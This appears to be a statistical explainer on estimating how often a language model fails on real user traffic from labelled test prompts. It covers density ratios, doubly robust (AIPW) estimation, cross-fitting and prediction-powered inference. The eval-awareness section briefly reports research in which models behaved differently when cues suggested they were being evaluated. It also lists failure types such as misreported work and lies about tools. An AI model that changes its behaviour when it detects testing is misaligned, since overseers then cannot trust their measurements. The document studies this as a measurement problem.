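# Estimating how often a language model fails on real traffic from labelled evaluation prompts: doubly robust estimation and its limits

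## The rate to be estimated and the data available

The deployment failure rate of a language model is the share of real users' prompts to which the model gives a bad response. A bad response might be instructions for a violent crime or an invented fact, depending on who is measuring. Developers would like to know this rate before they release a model. At that point they usually have a set of test prompts, with a label marking each response as a failure or not. The test prompts are very different from what users send, so the failure rate on them can differ from the deployment rate by a factor of a hundred or more. Statisticians have methods for estimating the deployment rate from the test results. One of these, doubly robust estimation, combines two corrections so that the estimate can still be accurate if either one is wrong.

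### Why a test score is not a rate in use

Developers choose evaluation prompts because they are hard, because an attacker might send them, or because the responses are easy to grade. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's main safety benchmark as "deliberately created to be difficult" and built around cases that earlier models handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It gives similar warnings about the tests for users under 18 and the test for factual errors, which draws on conversations where users had flagged a mistake. Tests built this way help developers find failures to fix, but their scores are useless as estimates of how often a model fails on real traffic.

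In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare OpenAI's "challenging prompts" scores with the rates they later measured in ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment on 21.0% of the challenging prompts but in only 63.4 of every 100,000 production responses, a gap of about 330 times. For violent content the figures were 16.9% and 13.7 per 100,000, a gap of more than 1,200 times. For extremism, the model failed on none of the challenging prompts but in 4.6 of every 100,000 production responses. The scores are therefore useless as estimates of production rates, and no single conversion factor can correct them. The challenging prompts were real user prompts, but OpenAI had selected them because they had led a model to misbehave, and that selection was enough to make the scores unrepresentative of ordinary use.

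The scores are also a poor guide to whether the production failure rate is rising or falling. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases where a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, and the failure rate on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction in 7 of them. Three of the six misses are somewhat unfair to count, because they concern extremism, where the test score was zero for every model and so could not show a change. The other three are real misses, including one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, where failures on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the test but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in production.

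### Definitions

Let x be a prompt, meaning everything the model receives before it responds: the operator's instructions, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the user's latest message. Let Y be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. The labelled evaluation prompts come from the evaluation distribution, P, and the prompts that real users send come from the deployment distribution, Q.

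The failure function, μ(x), is the probability that a single response to prompt x is a failure when the model runs at the settings it will have in use. It is a probability because the model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer once and an unsafe answer the next time. Many published scores measure something else. For example, in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra (a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. A prompt with μ(x) = 1% has a 14% chance of producing at least one failure in 15 independent tries, so such a score cannot be used in place of μ(x).

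The deployment failure rate, θ, is the average of the failure function over the deployment distribution:

θ = E_Q[μ(X)]

Here E_Q is the average over prompts from Q, and X is a prompt picked at random. The raw evaluation score estimates E_P[μ(X)], the average of μ over prompts from P rather than Q.

The last definition is the density ratio, also called the importance weight:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

A prompt with a ratio of 5 is five times as common in deployment as in evaluation, and one with a ratio of 0.01 is one hundredth as common.

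### What to fix before estimating anything

θ is not one number until the developer has settled what to count, and over what. The harm category comes first. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour for GPT-5.4 and froze a separate grading procedure for each. The production rates ran from 2.2 per 100,000, for signs that the model thought it was being tested, to 322.3 for fabricated facts. Fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misreported work and lies about tools together made up about 70% of the sum of the 20 rates, so a pooled "failure rate" would have revealed little about self-harm, at 3.7 per 100,000. The exact boundary of a category matters as well. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company cautions that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot.

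The rate also depends on whether failures are counted per response, per conversation or per user, and the results can differ widely. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. (These rates describe what users write, not model failures, but the choice of unit matters in the same way.) For suicidal thoughts, it estimated 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but these two figures are harder to compare because the user figure counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also counts implicit ones.

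No fixed formula converts a failure rate from one unit to another. Suppose a model fails on 58 of every 100,000 prompts and a user sends 50 prompts a week. If failures were independent, about 2.9% of such users would see at least one in a week. But failures cluster, because someone who asks one dangerous question tends to ask several, so the same 58 failures affect fewer people. The unit also determines whose behaviour dominates Q. If the developer samples individual turns uniformly, as Williams and colleagues did, a person who sends a thousand messages counts a thousand times as much as a person who sends one. From here on, the unit is a single response, and its prompt is the whole conversation up to that point.

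The time window needs a start date and an end date. Williams and colleagues committed in advance to the period from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's launch. The choice of window matters because, in their data, the typical category varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) complicate that comparison. The developer must also decide whose traffic counts. The production figures from Williams and colleagues exclude enterprise customers, API users, temporary chats and every conversation with a file attached. θ is well defined for the remaining traffic, but it provides little information about the customers left out.

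### The two samples

The developer has n labelled evaluation prompts, which are pairs (X, Y) with X drawn from P, and N unlabelled live prompts drawn from Q. The live sample is usually much larger, because prompts are easier to collect than responses are to judge. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) give a typical example of this imbalance in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. Social media companies hold the text of billions of comments a day, but it takes a person's time to give any one of them a definite label.

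Developers rarely draw evaluation prompts at random. They write them, collect them from old incidents or generate them from templates, so P is an idealisation of whatever process produced the set. Fifty variations on one template also carry less information than fifty separate prompts. Some labels may also be missing, and not at random. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that human raters may opt out of rating the most sensitive content, which leaves the labelled part of the sample unrepresentative even of P. Their weight corrects for this by dividing the density ratio by the probability that a rater completes the rating. The available labels also contain errors, whether a person or another model assigned them.

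The live prompts are private, so researchers outside the company generally cannot get them. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had recent OpenAI models write new responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the resulting failure rates were within roughly a factor of three of the production rates, which makes WildChat a tolerable stand-in for Q in ordinary chat. It was much worse for the failures most closely tied to agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps, because it has few such conversations.

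### An example with three types of prompt

Suppose a developer has 5,000 labelled evaluation prompts and 100,000 unlabelled live prompts. Every prompt is ordinary, sensitive or adversarial, and within a type all prompts are equally likely to cause a failure. The developer does not know the true values, which are given below.

| Type | Share of evaluation | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Density ratio | Expected failures among 5,000 evaluation prompts | Failures per 100,000 live prompts |
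|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 97% | 0.02% | 4.85 | 0.2 | 19.4 |
| Sensitive | 30% | 2.9% | 1% | 0.097 | 15 | 29 |
| Adversarial | 50% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.002 | 250 | 10 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 265.2 | 58.4 |

The evaluation failure rate is 265 in 5,000, or 5.3%. The deployment failure rate is 58 in 100,000, or 0.058%, about ninety times lower. The same model is used in both settings and behaves the same way on each type of prompt, so the rates differ only because the mixture of prompt types differs.

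Adversarial prompts cause 94% of the failures in the evaluation but only 17% of those in deployment. Ordinary prompts cause a third of the failures in deployment because there are so many of them, but the evaluation set would contain only 0.2 ordinary failures on average, and usually none. The evaluation therefore provides a lot of information about the type of prompt that contributes least to θ and almost none about a type that contributes a lot. However, 5,000 randomly chosen live prompts would yield only about three failures of any kind, so a developer might still hope to make some use of the 265 failures it already has.

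### From evaluation labels to the deployment rate

Two assumptions make the conversion possible. Covariate shift means that the prompts differ between the two distributions but the failure function is the same. (The name dates from work by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000; "covariate" is the statistician's word for an input feature.) Overlap means that every kind of prompt that occurs in deployment also has some chance of occurring in evaluation: wherever Q(x) is above zero, P(x) is too. Given both, the derivation takes two lines:

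θ = E_Q[μ(X)] = Σ Q(x) μ(x) = Σ P(x) w(x) μ(x)

 = E_P[w(X) μ(X)] = E_P[w(X) Y]

The sums run over all possible prompts. The first line multiplies and divides by P(x), which overlap allows. The second replaces μ(x) with the observed label Y, whose average among evaluation prompts equal to x is μ(x). The same μ applies to live prompts under the covariate shift assumption. The right-hand side contains only evaluation prompts, their labels and the weights. In the example, 0.20 × 4.85 × 0.0002 + 0.30 × 0.097 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.002 × 0.10 comes to 0.00058, the true rate.

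Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, start from the same identity and show that estimation is impossible if the two distributions share no prompts. Even knowing both distributions exactly doesn't help, because the labels give no information about failures on real traffic. A partial lack of overlap is harder to notice. If we remove the ordinary prompts from the example's evaluation set and leave the other weights unchanged, the weighted sum still gives a plausible 39 per 100,000, but it counts the missing 97% of traffic as free of failures. Overlap is enough to make the identity true, but to get a precise estimate from a finite sample, Adil and Błasiok also need the ratio to stay within reasonable bounds for most prompts.

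Covariate shift assumes that a given prompt is equally likely to cause a failure in testing and in live traffic. This holds if the same model runs with the same settings, because its chance of failure then depends only on its input. The assumption can fail if the tested system is not the deployed one. OpenAI, for example, runs its safety benchmarks on the model alone, without the additional safeguards that surround it in the product. Labels from such a test describe the failure function of the bare model, and reweighting the prompts cannot turn that into the failure function of the product. The assumption can also fail because of limits on what an analyst can measure about a prompt.

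### Embeddings, and what they leave out

In the example, the developer could estimate each density ratio by counting prompts of each type. Ordinary prompts make up 97,000 of the 100,000 live prompts and 1,000 of the 5,000 evaluation prompts, so their ratio is 0.97/0.20, or 4.85. Real prompts do not come sorted by type. Counting exact texts would not work either, because almost every prompt longer than a few words occurs only once, and the two samples may have none in common. Even measuring how far apart two large bodies of text are is not simple. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), which studies the related gap between the prompts in a model's training data and the prompts users send later, puts this difficulty first among the obstacles.

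Analysts usually get around this problem by replacing each text with an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embedding comes from a neural network trained on large amounts of text, typically so that passages of similar meaning get similar vectors. Two differently worded requests for help with a tax form should have vectors close together, and a request for a poem should have one further away. The individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could name, but comparing the vectors lets the analyst estimate how common similar prompts are, rather than how common one exact prompt is. Guerdan and colleagues embed both the prompt and the response, then reduce the result to fewer dimensions. A developer who has live prompts but no responses to them yet can embed only the prompts.

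The drawback is that both assumptions must now hold for the embedding instead of the full text. Prompts with the same embedding must fail equally often in evaluation and in deployment. Guerdan and colleagues, who call this "no concept drift", note that the measured features must be rich enough to account for the ratings in both populations. There is good reason to doubt this assumption here. Developers often keep a prompt because an older model failed on it, and such a prompt is probably harder than prompts with similar embeddings, in ways the embedding doesn't capture. If live sensitive prompts in the example failed 0.5% of the time, against 1% for those in the evaluation set, the true rate would be 44 per 100,000, but the estimate would be 58 even with perfect weights.

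Test prompts can also look like tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations, using long tasks in which the model encounters a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. The cues behind such a gap are in principle part of x, but an embedding that mostly records a prompt's topic may well lose them. Reweighting would then overstate how often the model fails in real use.

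The estimate can also be too optimistic. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026), this happened on two altered versions of a mathematics benchmark when a doubly robust estimate adjusted only for observed differences. The gap was larger on the version that changed the logic of the problems than on the one that changed only surface details, such as the numbers. A developer therefore cannot assume that the estimate errs on the side of caution. Richer features make the covariate shift assumption more plausible, but they also make evaluation prompts easier to distinguish from real traffic, which reduces overlap.

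### The same problem elsewhere

Other fields face the same problem. Zou and colleagues trace the task of combining a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one through decades of work on missing data, survey sampling and causal inference. In missing-data terms, the live prompts are records with missing outcomes. Medical researchers meet the problem when they apply a clinical trial's result to a population that is older or sicker than the volunteers. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses a related problem, using health records to estimate how well a prediction model will perform in a new setting before it is deployed there. In that case, past decisions also determine which patients have an observed outcome.

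Correcting for an unrepresentative sample is harder for language-model evaluations than for surveys. A polling organisation that deliberately interviews too many people from a small region knows their sampling probability and can divide by it. The sampling probabilities for a hand-assembled evaluation set are unknown, so the developer has to estimate w(x) from the text of the evaluation prompts and the real traffic.

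## Combining predictions and weights in one estimator

A developer who does not know the density ratio can either estimate the failure function and average its predictions over live prompts, or estimate the density ratio and reweight the labels. Each method relies on one fitted model and gives a wrong answer if that model is wrong. The augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator uses both models. Its bias depends on the product of their errors, so the bias is small if either error is small enough.

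### Predicting or reweighting

An outcome model, μ̂(x), is a fitted model that predicts the probability of failure from features of the prompt. (A hat marks a quantity estimated from data.) The developer fits it to the n labelled evaluation prompts, applies it to the N live prompts and averages the predictions:

θ̂_out = (1/N) Σ_live μ̂(X)

The live sample is large, so this average is usually stable, but it can be wrong because the model has to extrapolate. In the three-type example, the model is fitted mostly to sensitive and adversarial prompts, then used to predict failures in traffic that is almost all ordinary. Tiny errors on ordinary prompts can therefore change the estimate a lot. If the model gives them a 0.05% chance of failure instead of the true 0.02%, it adds 29 per 100,000 to the estimate, which is half the true rate of 58. The labels do little to prevent this error, because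 usually none of the ordinary evaluation prompts fails.

The weighting estimator needs no model of failures. It multiplies each label by an estimated density ratio, ŵ(x):

θ̂_wt = (1/n) Σ_eval ŵ(X) Y

If the ratios are exactly right, this estimator is unbiased whatever the failure function is. Survey statisticians have used the idea since Horvitz and Thompson proposed it in 1952. However, every failure adds ŵ/n to the estimate, so a few large ratios can dominate it. One failure with a ratio above n would put the estimated rate above 100%. In *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) describe a simulation with samples of 1,000 in which one observation had an estimated weight of more than 17,000. For a yes-or-no outcome, that could have meant an estimated rate of over 1,700%.

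The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

θ̂_sn = Σ_eval ŵ(X) Y / Σ_eval ŵ(X)

The true density ratio averages 1 over the evaluation distribution, so this division removes any error that scales all the ratios by the same factor. The result is a weighted average of zeros and ones, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The division introduces a small bias that disappears as n grows. Robins and colleagues show that, even with known weights, no exactly unbiased estimator of a yes-or-no average can guarantee an estimate in that range.

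In their simulation, with a correct model for the weights, normalising the weights cut the mean squared error from 26.5 to 3.4. The outcome averaged 210, so random variation in the total weight moved the unnormalised estimate a long way. When failures are as rare as in the three-type example, almost every label is zero, so normalising barely changes the variance.

### The AIPW estimator

The AIPW estimator starts from the outcome model's average prediction on live prompts and adds the weighted average of its errors on evaluation prompts:

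θ̂_AIPW = (1/N) Σ_live μ̂(X) + (1/n) Σ_eval ŵ(X) [Y − μ̂(X)]

The second term corrects for the outcome model's errors, which the developer can measure only on evaluation prompts because live prompts have no labels. The density ratios reweight these errors to match the mixture of prompts in real traffic. For example, if the outcome model predicts a 0.8% failure rate for sensitive prompts but the language model fails on 1% of them, the correction adds the missing 0.2 percentage points, multiplied by the estimated share of sensitive prompts in traffic.

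Both simpler estimators are special cases of this one. Setting μ̂ to zero everywhere gives the weighting estimator, and setting ŵ to zero leaves only the outcome model's estimate. A developer can also self-normalise the correction by dividing it by the sum of the weights.

In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2007) trace the doubly robust estimator to the survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who proposed it in 1976 for surveys whose designers knew every sampling probability. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently developed a more general version in 1994 for regression with missing data, and their work gave the estimator its present name. Bang and Robins recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use in 2005. In 2018 Chernozhukov and co-authors worked out how to combine such estimators with machine-learning models, the version relevant to text.

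### Where double robustness comes from

Take the two fitted functions as fixed, which is reasonable if the developer fitted them on other data. The average value of the AIPW estimator over repeated samples is then

E[θ̂_AIPW] = E_Q[μ̂] + E_P[ŵ(μ − μ̂)]

 = E_P[w μ̂] + E_P[ŵ(μ − μ̂)]

The second line uses the same change of distribution as before. Subtracting the true rate, θ = E_P[w μ], and collecting terms gives the bias:

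E[θ̂_AIPW] − θ = E_P[(ŵ − w)(μ − μ̂)]

This formula for the bias is exact for any sample size. The first bracket is zero for every prompt if the density ratio is right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. The bias is therefore zero if either one is right, however wrong the other is. This property is called double robustness. The same formula gives the bias of the simpler estimators, which is E_P[(ŵ − w)μ] for weighting and E_Q[μ̂ − μ] for the outcome model.

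Usually both models are somewhat wrong. Suppose the developer in the three-type example estimates density ratios of 4.6, 0.263 and 0.002. These ratios imply that traffic is 92% ordinary and 7.9% sensitive, when the true shares are 97% and 2.9%. The table combines these ratios with each of two possible outcome models.

| | Ordinary | Sensitive | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| True density ratio | 4.85 | 0.097 | 0.002 |
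| Estimated density ratio | 4.6 | 0.263 | 0.002 |
| True failure rate | 0.02% | 1% | 10% |
| First outcome model | 0.05% | 0.8% | 10% |
| Second outcome model | 0.03% | 0.6% | 10% |

With the first outcome model, the weighting estimator overestimates the failure rate by 49 per 100,000 on average, the outcome-model estimator by 23, and the AIPW estimator by 11.5. Ordinary prompts contribute 0.20 × (−0.25) × (−0.0003), or 1.5 per 100,000, to the AIPW bias, and sensitive prompts contribute 0.30 × 0.166 × 0.002, or 10 per 100,000. Adversarial prompts contribute nothing because both models are correct for them. AIPW therefore has half the bias of the outcome-model estimator and about a quarter of the bias of the weighting estimator, even though neither model is fully correct.

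The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the bias to at most the root-mean-square error of the ratios multiplied by the root-mean-square error of the outcome model, with both averages taken over the evaluation distribution. Here the ratios have an error of 0.144 and the outcome model has an error of 0.11 percentage points, so the limit is 16 per 100,000. The outcome model's error is nearly twice the failure rate being estimated. When failures are rare, an outcome model can look excellent by ordinary standards and still be too inaccurate for this purpose.

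### Cross-fitting

The bias formula treats the fitted functions as fixed, so it does not hold if the developer fits them on the same evaluation prompts used in the correction term. A flexible outcome model partly memorises the labels it was fitted on, which makes its errors on those prompts too small. In the extreme case it reproduces every label, so the errors and the correction are all zero. The AIPW estimate is then just the outcome model's average prediction, with all of its bias.

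Estimates of the density ratio have a similar problem. Many methods estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell live prompts from evaluation prompts. A classifier that has memorised particular evaluation prompts will overestimate the probability that they are evaluation prompts, which makes their estimated ratios too low.

Cross-fitting avoids this without wasting labels. In the version that Guerdan and colleagues use for language-model evaluation, the steps are:

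1. Split the evaluation prompts at random into K folds of equal size.
2. Set one fold aside, and fit the outcome model to the prompts and labels in the other folds.
3. Fit the density ratio to the prompts in those same other folds, together with the live prompts.
4. Compute the AIPW estimate, averaging the outcome model's predictions over all the live prompts and its weighted errors over the fold set aside.
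5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each fold, then average the K estimates.

The live prompts do not have to be split, because the outcome model never trains on them and the correction uses the density ratio only on evaluation prompts from the held-out fold.

Folds protect against memorising only if they are really separate. If an evaluation set has fifty variations on one template, all fifty should go in the same fold, because a model fitted to forty of them has more or less been fitted to the other ten. Any tuning, such as choosing how many embedding dimensions to keep, should also exclude the held-out fold.

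### The standard error

The AIPW estimate varies from sample to sample for two reasons, and its variance has a term for each:

SE² ≈ Var_Q[μ̂(X)] / N + E_P[ŵ(X)² (Y − μ̂(X))²] / n

The first term comes from the random choice of live prompts and the second from the evaluation prompts and their labels. The developer replaces each average with the sample average, computed fold by fold. An approximate 95% confidence interval is θ̂_AIPW ± 1.96 × SE.

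In the three-type example, suppose the developer knows both the failure function and the density ratio exactly. The estimate then has no bias. The live prompts contribute a standard error of 1 per 100,000, but the evaluation prompts contribute 44. The true rate is 58, so an interval of typical width centred on it would run from −28 to 145. Collecting more live prompts would not help. With the same mixture of evaluation prompts, the developer would need about 97,000 labels to reduce the standard error to 10.

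Ordinary prompts are only a fifth of the evaluation set but account for 97% of the second term, because they have the largest weights and even a perfect outcome model cannot predict which one in 5,000 will fail. For the same reason, knowing the failure function makes the estimate almost no more precise than weighting with the true ratios, which also has a standard error of 44. AIPW improves precision when the outcome model explains much of the variation in the labels, which no model can do when failures are this rare.

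Effective sample size is a common summary of how much precision the weights cost. It is the number of equally weighted prompts that would carry about as much information as the weighted sample:

n_eff = n / E_P[w(X)²]

In the example this is 5,000 / 4.71, or 1,062. The figure is close to 1,000, the number of ordinary prompts, because those prompts carry nearly all of the weight. Developers can compute it from a sample as (Σŵ)² / Σŵ². This formula ignores the labels and assumes the estimated ratios are correct, so the result is an unreliable warning sign. The incorrect ratios in the table above give about 1,175, which looks better than the 1,062 from the correct ratios.

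The confidence interval has a more serious problem, because it relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed. There is an 82% chance that none of the 1,000 ordinary evaluation prompts fails. In that case, even with both functions known, the AIPW estimate is about 39 per 100,000. The estimated standard error is only about 8, because no large weighted error enters the sum. A typical interval then runs from 24 to 54 and misses the true rate of 58. If one ordinary prompt fails, the estimate jumps by 97. Overall, fewer than half of these nominal 95% intervals would contain the true rate. Neither double robustness nor cross-fitting can fix this, because the cause is a shortage of failures among heavily weighted prompts.

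### What valid intervals require

When failures are common enough for the normal approximation to work, double robustness means that the AIPW estimate is consistent, so it approaches the true rate as the samples grow, if the error in either model goes to zero and the other error stays bounded. Consistency alone does not guarantee a valid interval.

The width of the interval shrinks like 1/√n. If the bias shrinks no faster, it remains a fixed fraction of the width or comes to exceed it, and the interval misses the true failure rate too often however much data the developer collects. Valid intervals therefore require the product of the two root-mean-square errors to shrink faster than 1/√n. Guerdan and colleagues note that this happens if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). AIPW's main practical advantage is that it can work with two models that both converge slowly. A single-model estimator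 needs its model to converge at about 1/√n, which flexible machine-learning models rarely do.

The condition also limits the "either model" guarantee. If the estimated density ratio stays wrong no matter how much data we collect, the outcome model's error must shrink faster than 1/√n on its own. Older results avoid this by assuming that one of the models is a correctly specified regression with a fixed number of coefficients. The error of such a model shrinks at the rate 1/√n, and statisticians can include it in the variance.

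More labels narrow the interval, but they can also make it less trustworthy if the models don't improve with them. Kang and Schafer give a rule of thumb that intervals start to deteriorate when the bias exceeds about 40% of the standard error. With the first outcome model and the estimated ratios, the bias is 11.5 and the standard error is about 46, so the bias is 25% of the standard error. Ten times as many labels would cut the standard error to about 14.5. If the developer kept the same two models, the bias would still be 11.5, which is 79% of the smaller standard error.

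Whether real models can meet the n^(−1/4) condition depends heavily on dimension. Suppose all that is known about a function is that it has smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has, and that it depends on d numbers. A standard result in nonparametric statistics is that the best possible root-mean-square error then shrinks, in the worst case, like

n^(−s/(2s + d))

This rate is as fast as n^(−1/4) only if s/(2s + d) is at least 1/4, so s must be at least d/2, or greater than d/2 for a strictly faster rate. For an embedding of 768 numbers, both the failure function and the density ratio would need at least 384 derivatives. If they had only two, halving the error would take about 10^116 times as many prompts. Robins and colleagues considered even 20 to 100 continuous variables too many to model without strong assumptions.

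These figures are for the worst case, and the requirement is probably weaker for real text. Embeddings of real prompts may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, and failures may depend on only a few features. But a developer who relies on this is assuming structure that the general theory of AIPW does not guarantee. Guerdan and colleagues reduced their embeddings to 15 dimensions, which lowers the requirement to 7.5 derivatives but discards information about the prompt.

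Their experiments are the most direct evidence on how the estimators compare when the features come from text. They used two sets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES. In PRISM, users had been asked to discuss controversial topics in the labelled conversations but not in the target ones, and GPT-5 rated helpfulness in place of people. In DICES, people rated harmfulness, and the target conversations involved more kinds of harm than the labelled ones. The researchers varied the amount of shift, the share of missing ratings and the quality of an automated judge whose scores the outcome model used as a feature. The table shows averages over these conditions. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average.

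| Method | PRISM: average error (1–100 scale) | PRISM: coverage | DICES: average error (1–4 scale) | DICES: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Outcome model | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| AIPW, weight built from two separate models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| AIPW, weight fitted directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting was worse than making no adjustment, which suggests that the estimated weights were poor. AIPW still did best when the researchers fitted the weight directly, and its intervals were far more reliable than those from either model alone. On DICES, however, the way they fitted the weight changed the coverage from 32% to 86%, so the quality of the weights still mattered despite double robustness. The quantities estimated were average ratings on a scale, where every label is informative, so the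 results provide little evidence about failures that occur 58 times in 100,000.

Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, prove a similar result for finite samples in a related task, learning a predictor that works well on the deployment distribution. One term in their bound is four times the product of the two models' errors. Most of the other terms shrink as the samples grow, but they increase with the largest density ratio the fitted model can produce. Lee and Ma also describe work on treatment effects showing that doubly robust estimators achieve the best possible worst-case rate when the analyst knows nothing about the fitted models except how fast their errors shrink, so a better rate requires knowing more about the problem.

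### When both models are wrong

The second outcome model in the table above predicts failure rates of 0.03%, 0.6% and 10%. With this model, AIPW does much worse than the outcome model alone. The outcome model's average prediction is 56.5 per 100,000, which is 2 below the true rate. AIPW, using the same estimated ratios as before, averages 79 per 100,000, which is 20 too high.

The outcome model does well here by luck, because its errors nearly cancel. It overstates failures on ordinary prompts, which adds 10 per 100,000 to the estimate, and understates them on sensitive prompts, which subtracts 12. The correction term should add back the difference of 2, but the estimated ratios make sensitive prompts look almost three times as common in traffic as they are, so it adds 22. This outcome model's root-mean-square error is twice that of the first one.

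Kang and Schafer made this criticism in 2007, in what is still the standard warning about doubly robust methods. They were responding to Bang and Robins's claim that these estimators give an analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences". In Kang and Schafer's simulation, an analyst wants the average of an outcome but observes it for only about half of the people. Four hidden variables determine both the outcome and the chance of observing it. The analyst sees only distorted versions of these variables, and fits a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the chance of observing it. Both models are wrong, but their predictions have a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models, and the usual checks don't reveal the errors.

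AIPW performed as expected when either model was correct. When both were wrong, its root-mean-square error over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people was 157, against 12 for self-normalised weighting and 1.7 for the regression alone. A few extreme samples account for much of that gap, but AIPW also had the largest median error of the three, at 5.3 against 2.8 and 1.2. Kang and Schafer tried several other doubly robust estimators, and none beat the regression. They concluded that, in at least some settings, using two wrong models is no better than using one.

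Robins and colleagues replied that the cause was highly variable weights, a danger Robins had warned about in earlier papers. When they repeated the simulation, two of the 1,000 samples produced most of the variance. In the worse of the two, the misspecified model gave one observation a weight of 17,068 when it should have been 38.7. The AIPW estimate for that sample was −2,213, while the true average was 210.

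Some doubly robust estimators are much less sensitive to such weights. Self-normalising the correction cut the mean squared error from about 7,000 to 193. Other versions, most of which keep the estimate within the possible range of the outcome, cut it to between 8 and 15. The plain regression still had the lowest error, at 2.9.

Robins and colleagues also reversed the simulation, so that the analyst observed outcomes only for the people whose outcomes had been missing before. With both models wrong, the regression now had a mean squared error of 26.6. Every doubly robust estimator did better, with errors between 8.9 and 11.5, and raw weighting did best, at 6.4. So the ranking depended on which half of the data was missing. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, agreed that it would be just as easy to build an example that hurts the regression.

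Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, denied choosing their example to favour regression and said they had expected the doubly robust methods to do better. They found that the regression had done so well because it predicted too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes, and these errors almost cancelled among the unobserved people. The same thing happens with the second outcome model in the three-type example.

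The exchange shows that adding a correction with badly estimated weights can make a decent estimate much worse. In an earlier analysis of a clinical trial, Kang and Schafer had found a small advantage for a doubly robust method, but the smallest estimated probabilities there were 0.07 and 0.14, so no weight was larger than about 14. The exchange does not show that developers should prefer the outcome model alone. A developer has no labels on live traffic and so cannot know whether the outcome model's errors cancel, and it would be reckless to assume that they do. A good fit to the evaluation labels does not rule out bias on live traffic. In their rejoinder, Kang and Schafer describe a variant by the statistician Zhiqiang Tan in which the regression explained about 99% of the variation among observed people and was still biased for the unobserved people.

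In one of the replies, Tsiatis and Davidian suggest using the outcome model alone where the estimated probability of a label is very small, and AIPW elsewhere. For a language model, this would mean relying only on predictions for the kinds of live prompt that the evaluation set hardly covers. This prevents enormous weights, but labels would no longer correct those predictions.

Robins and colleagues recommend fitting many versions of both the density ratio model and the outcome model and comparing the estimates from every combination. If the density ratio is right, the estimates should agree whichever outcome model the analyst uses, and vice versa. They also propose estimators that remain consistent if any one of a larger number of models is correct. These estimators converge more slowly and have wider intervals, which Robins and colleagues consider a more honest reflection of the uncertainty.

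### Prediction-powered inference

Many researchers who evaluate language models know a version of this estimator as prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023. It starts with a prediction model f trained on other data, such as a language model that acts as a judge. In its simplest form, the estimate is

θ̂_PPI = (1/N) Σ_live f(X) + (1/n) Σ_eval [Y − f(X)]

This is the AIPW formula with f as the outcome model and every density ratio set to 1. Zou and colleagues prove more generally that prediction-powered estimators belong to the AIPW class. Later versions multiply the part that depends on f by a coefficient estimated from the data, so that bad predictions have less influence. With the right coefficient, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of an estimate from the labelled data alone, however poor f is. The variance reaches its lowest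 possible value only if f equals the true failure function, which Zou and colleagues call unrealistic, but the method is easy to compute and requires no new outcome model.

Setting every ratio to 1 makes sense only if the two samples come from the same distribution. In the three-type example, with the first outcome model as f, the simple formula gives 136 per 100,000. This is more than twice the true rate of 58, though much closer to it than the raw evaluation rate of 5,300. In the experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, a refined version called PPI++ had coverage of 0% on PRISM and 1% on DICES.

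Zou and colleagues extend the method to covariate shift by adding weights. To estimate an average over the unlabelled population, they weight by the odds that a prompt with given features is unlabelled, which equal the density ratio multiplied by N/n. The theory for this case assumes that the analyst knows those odds, as in a survey with a planned sampling scheme. Even arbitrarily bad predictions then cause no bias in large samples. This is only one of the two protections that double robustness provides, since accurate predictions do not correct for wrong weights. When the analyst has to estimate the chance that an observation has a label, Zou and colleagues require an estimate that converges at a rate of 1/√n, for example from a correctly specified parametric model, and this requirement is hard to meet with text embeddings.

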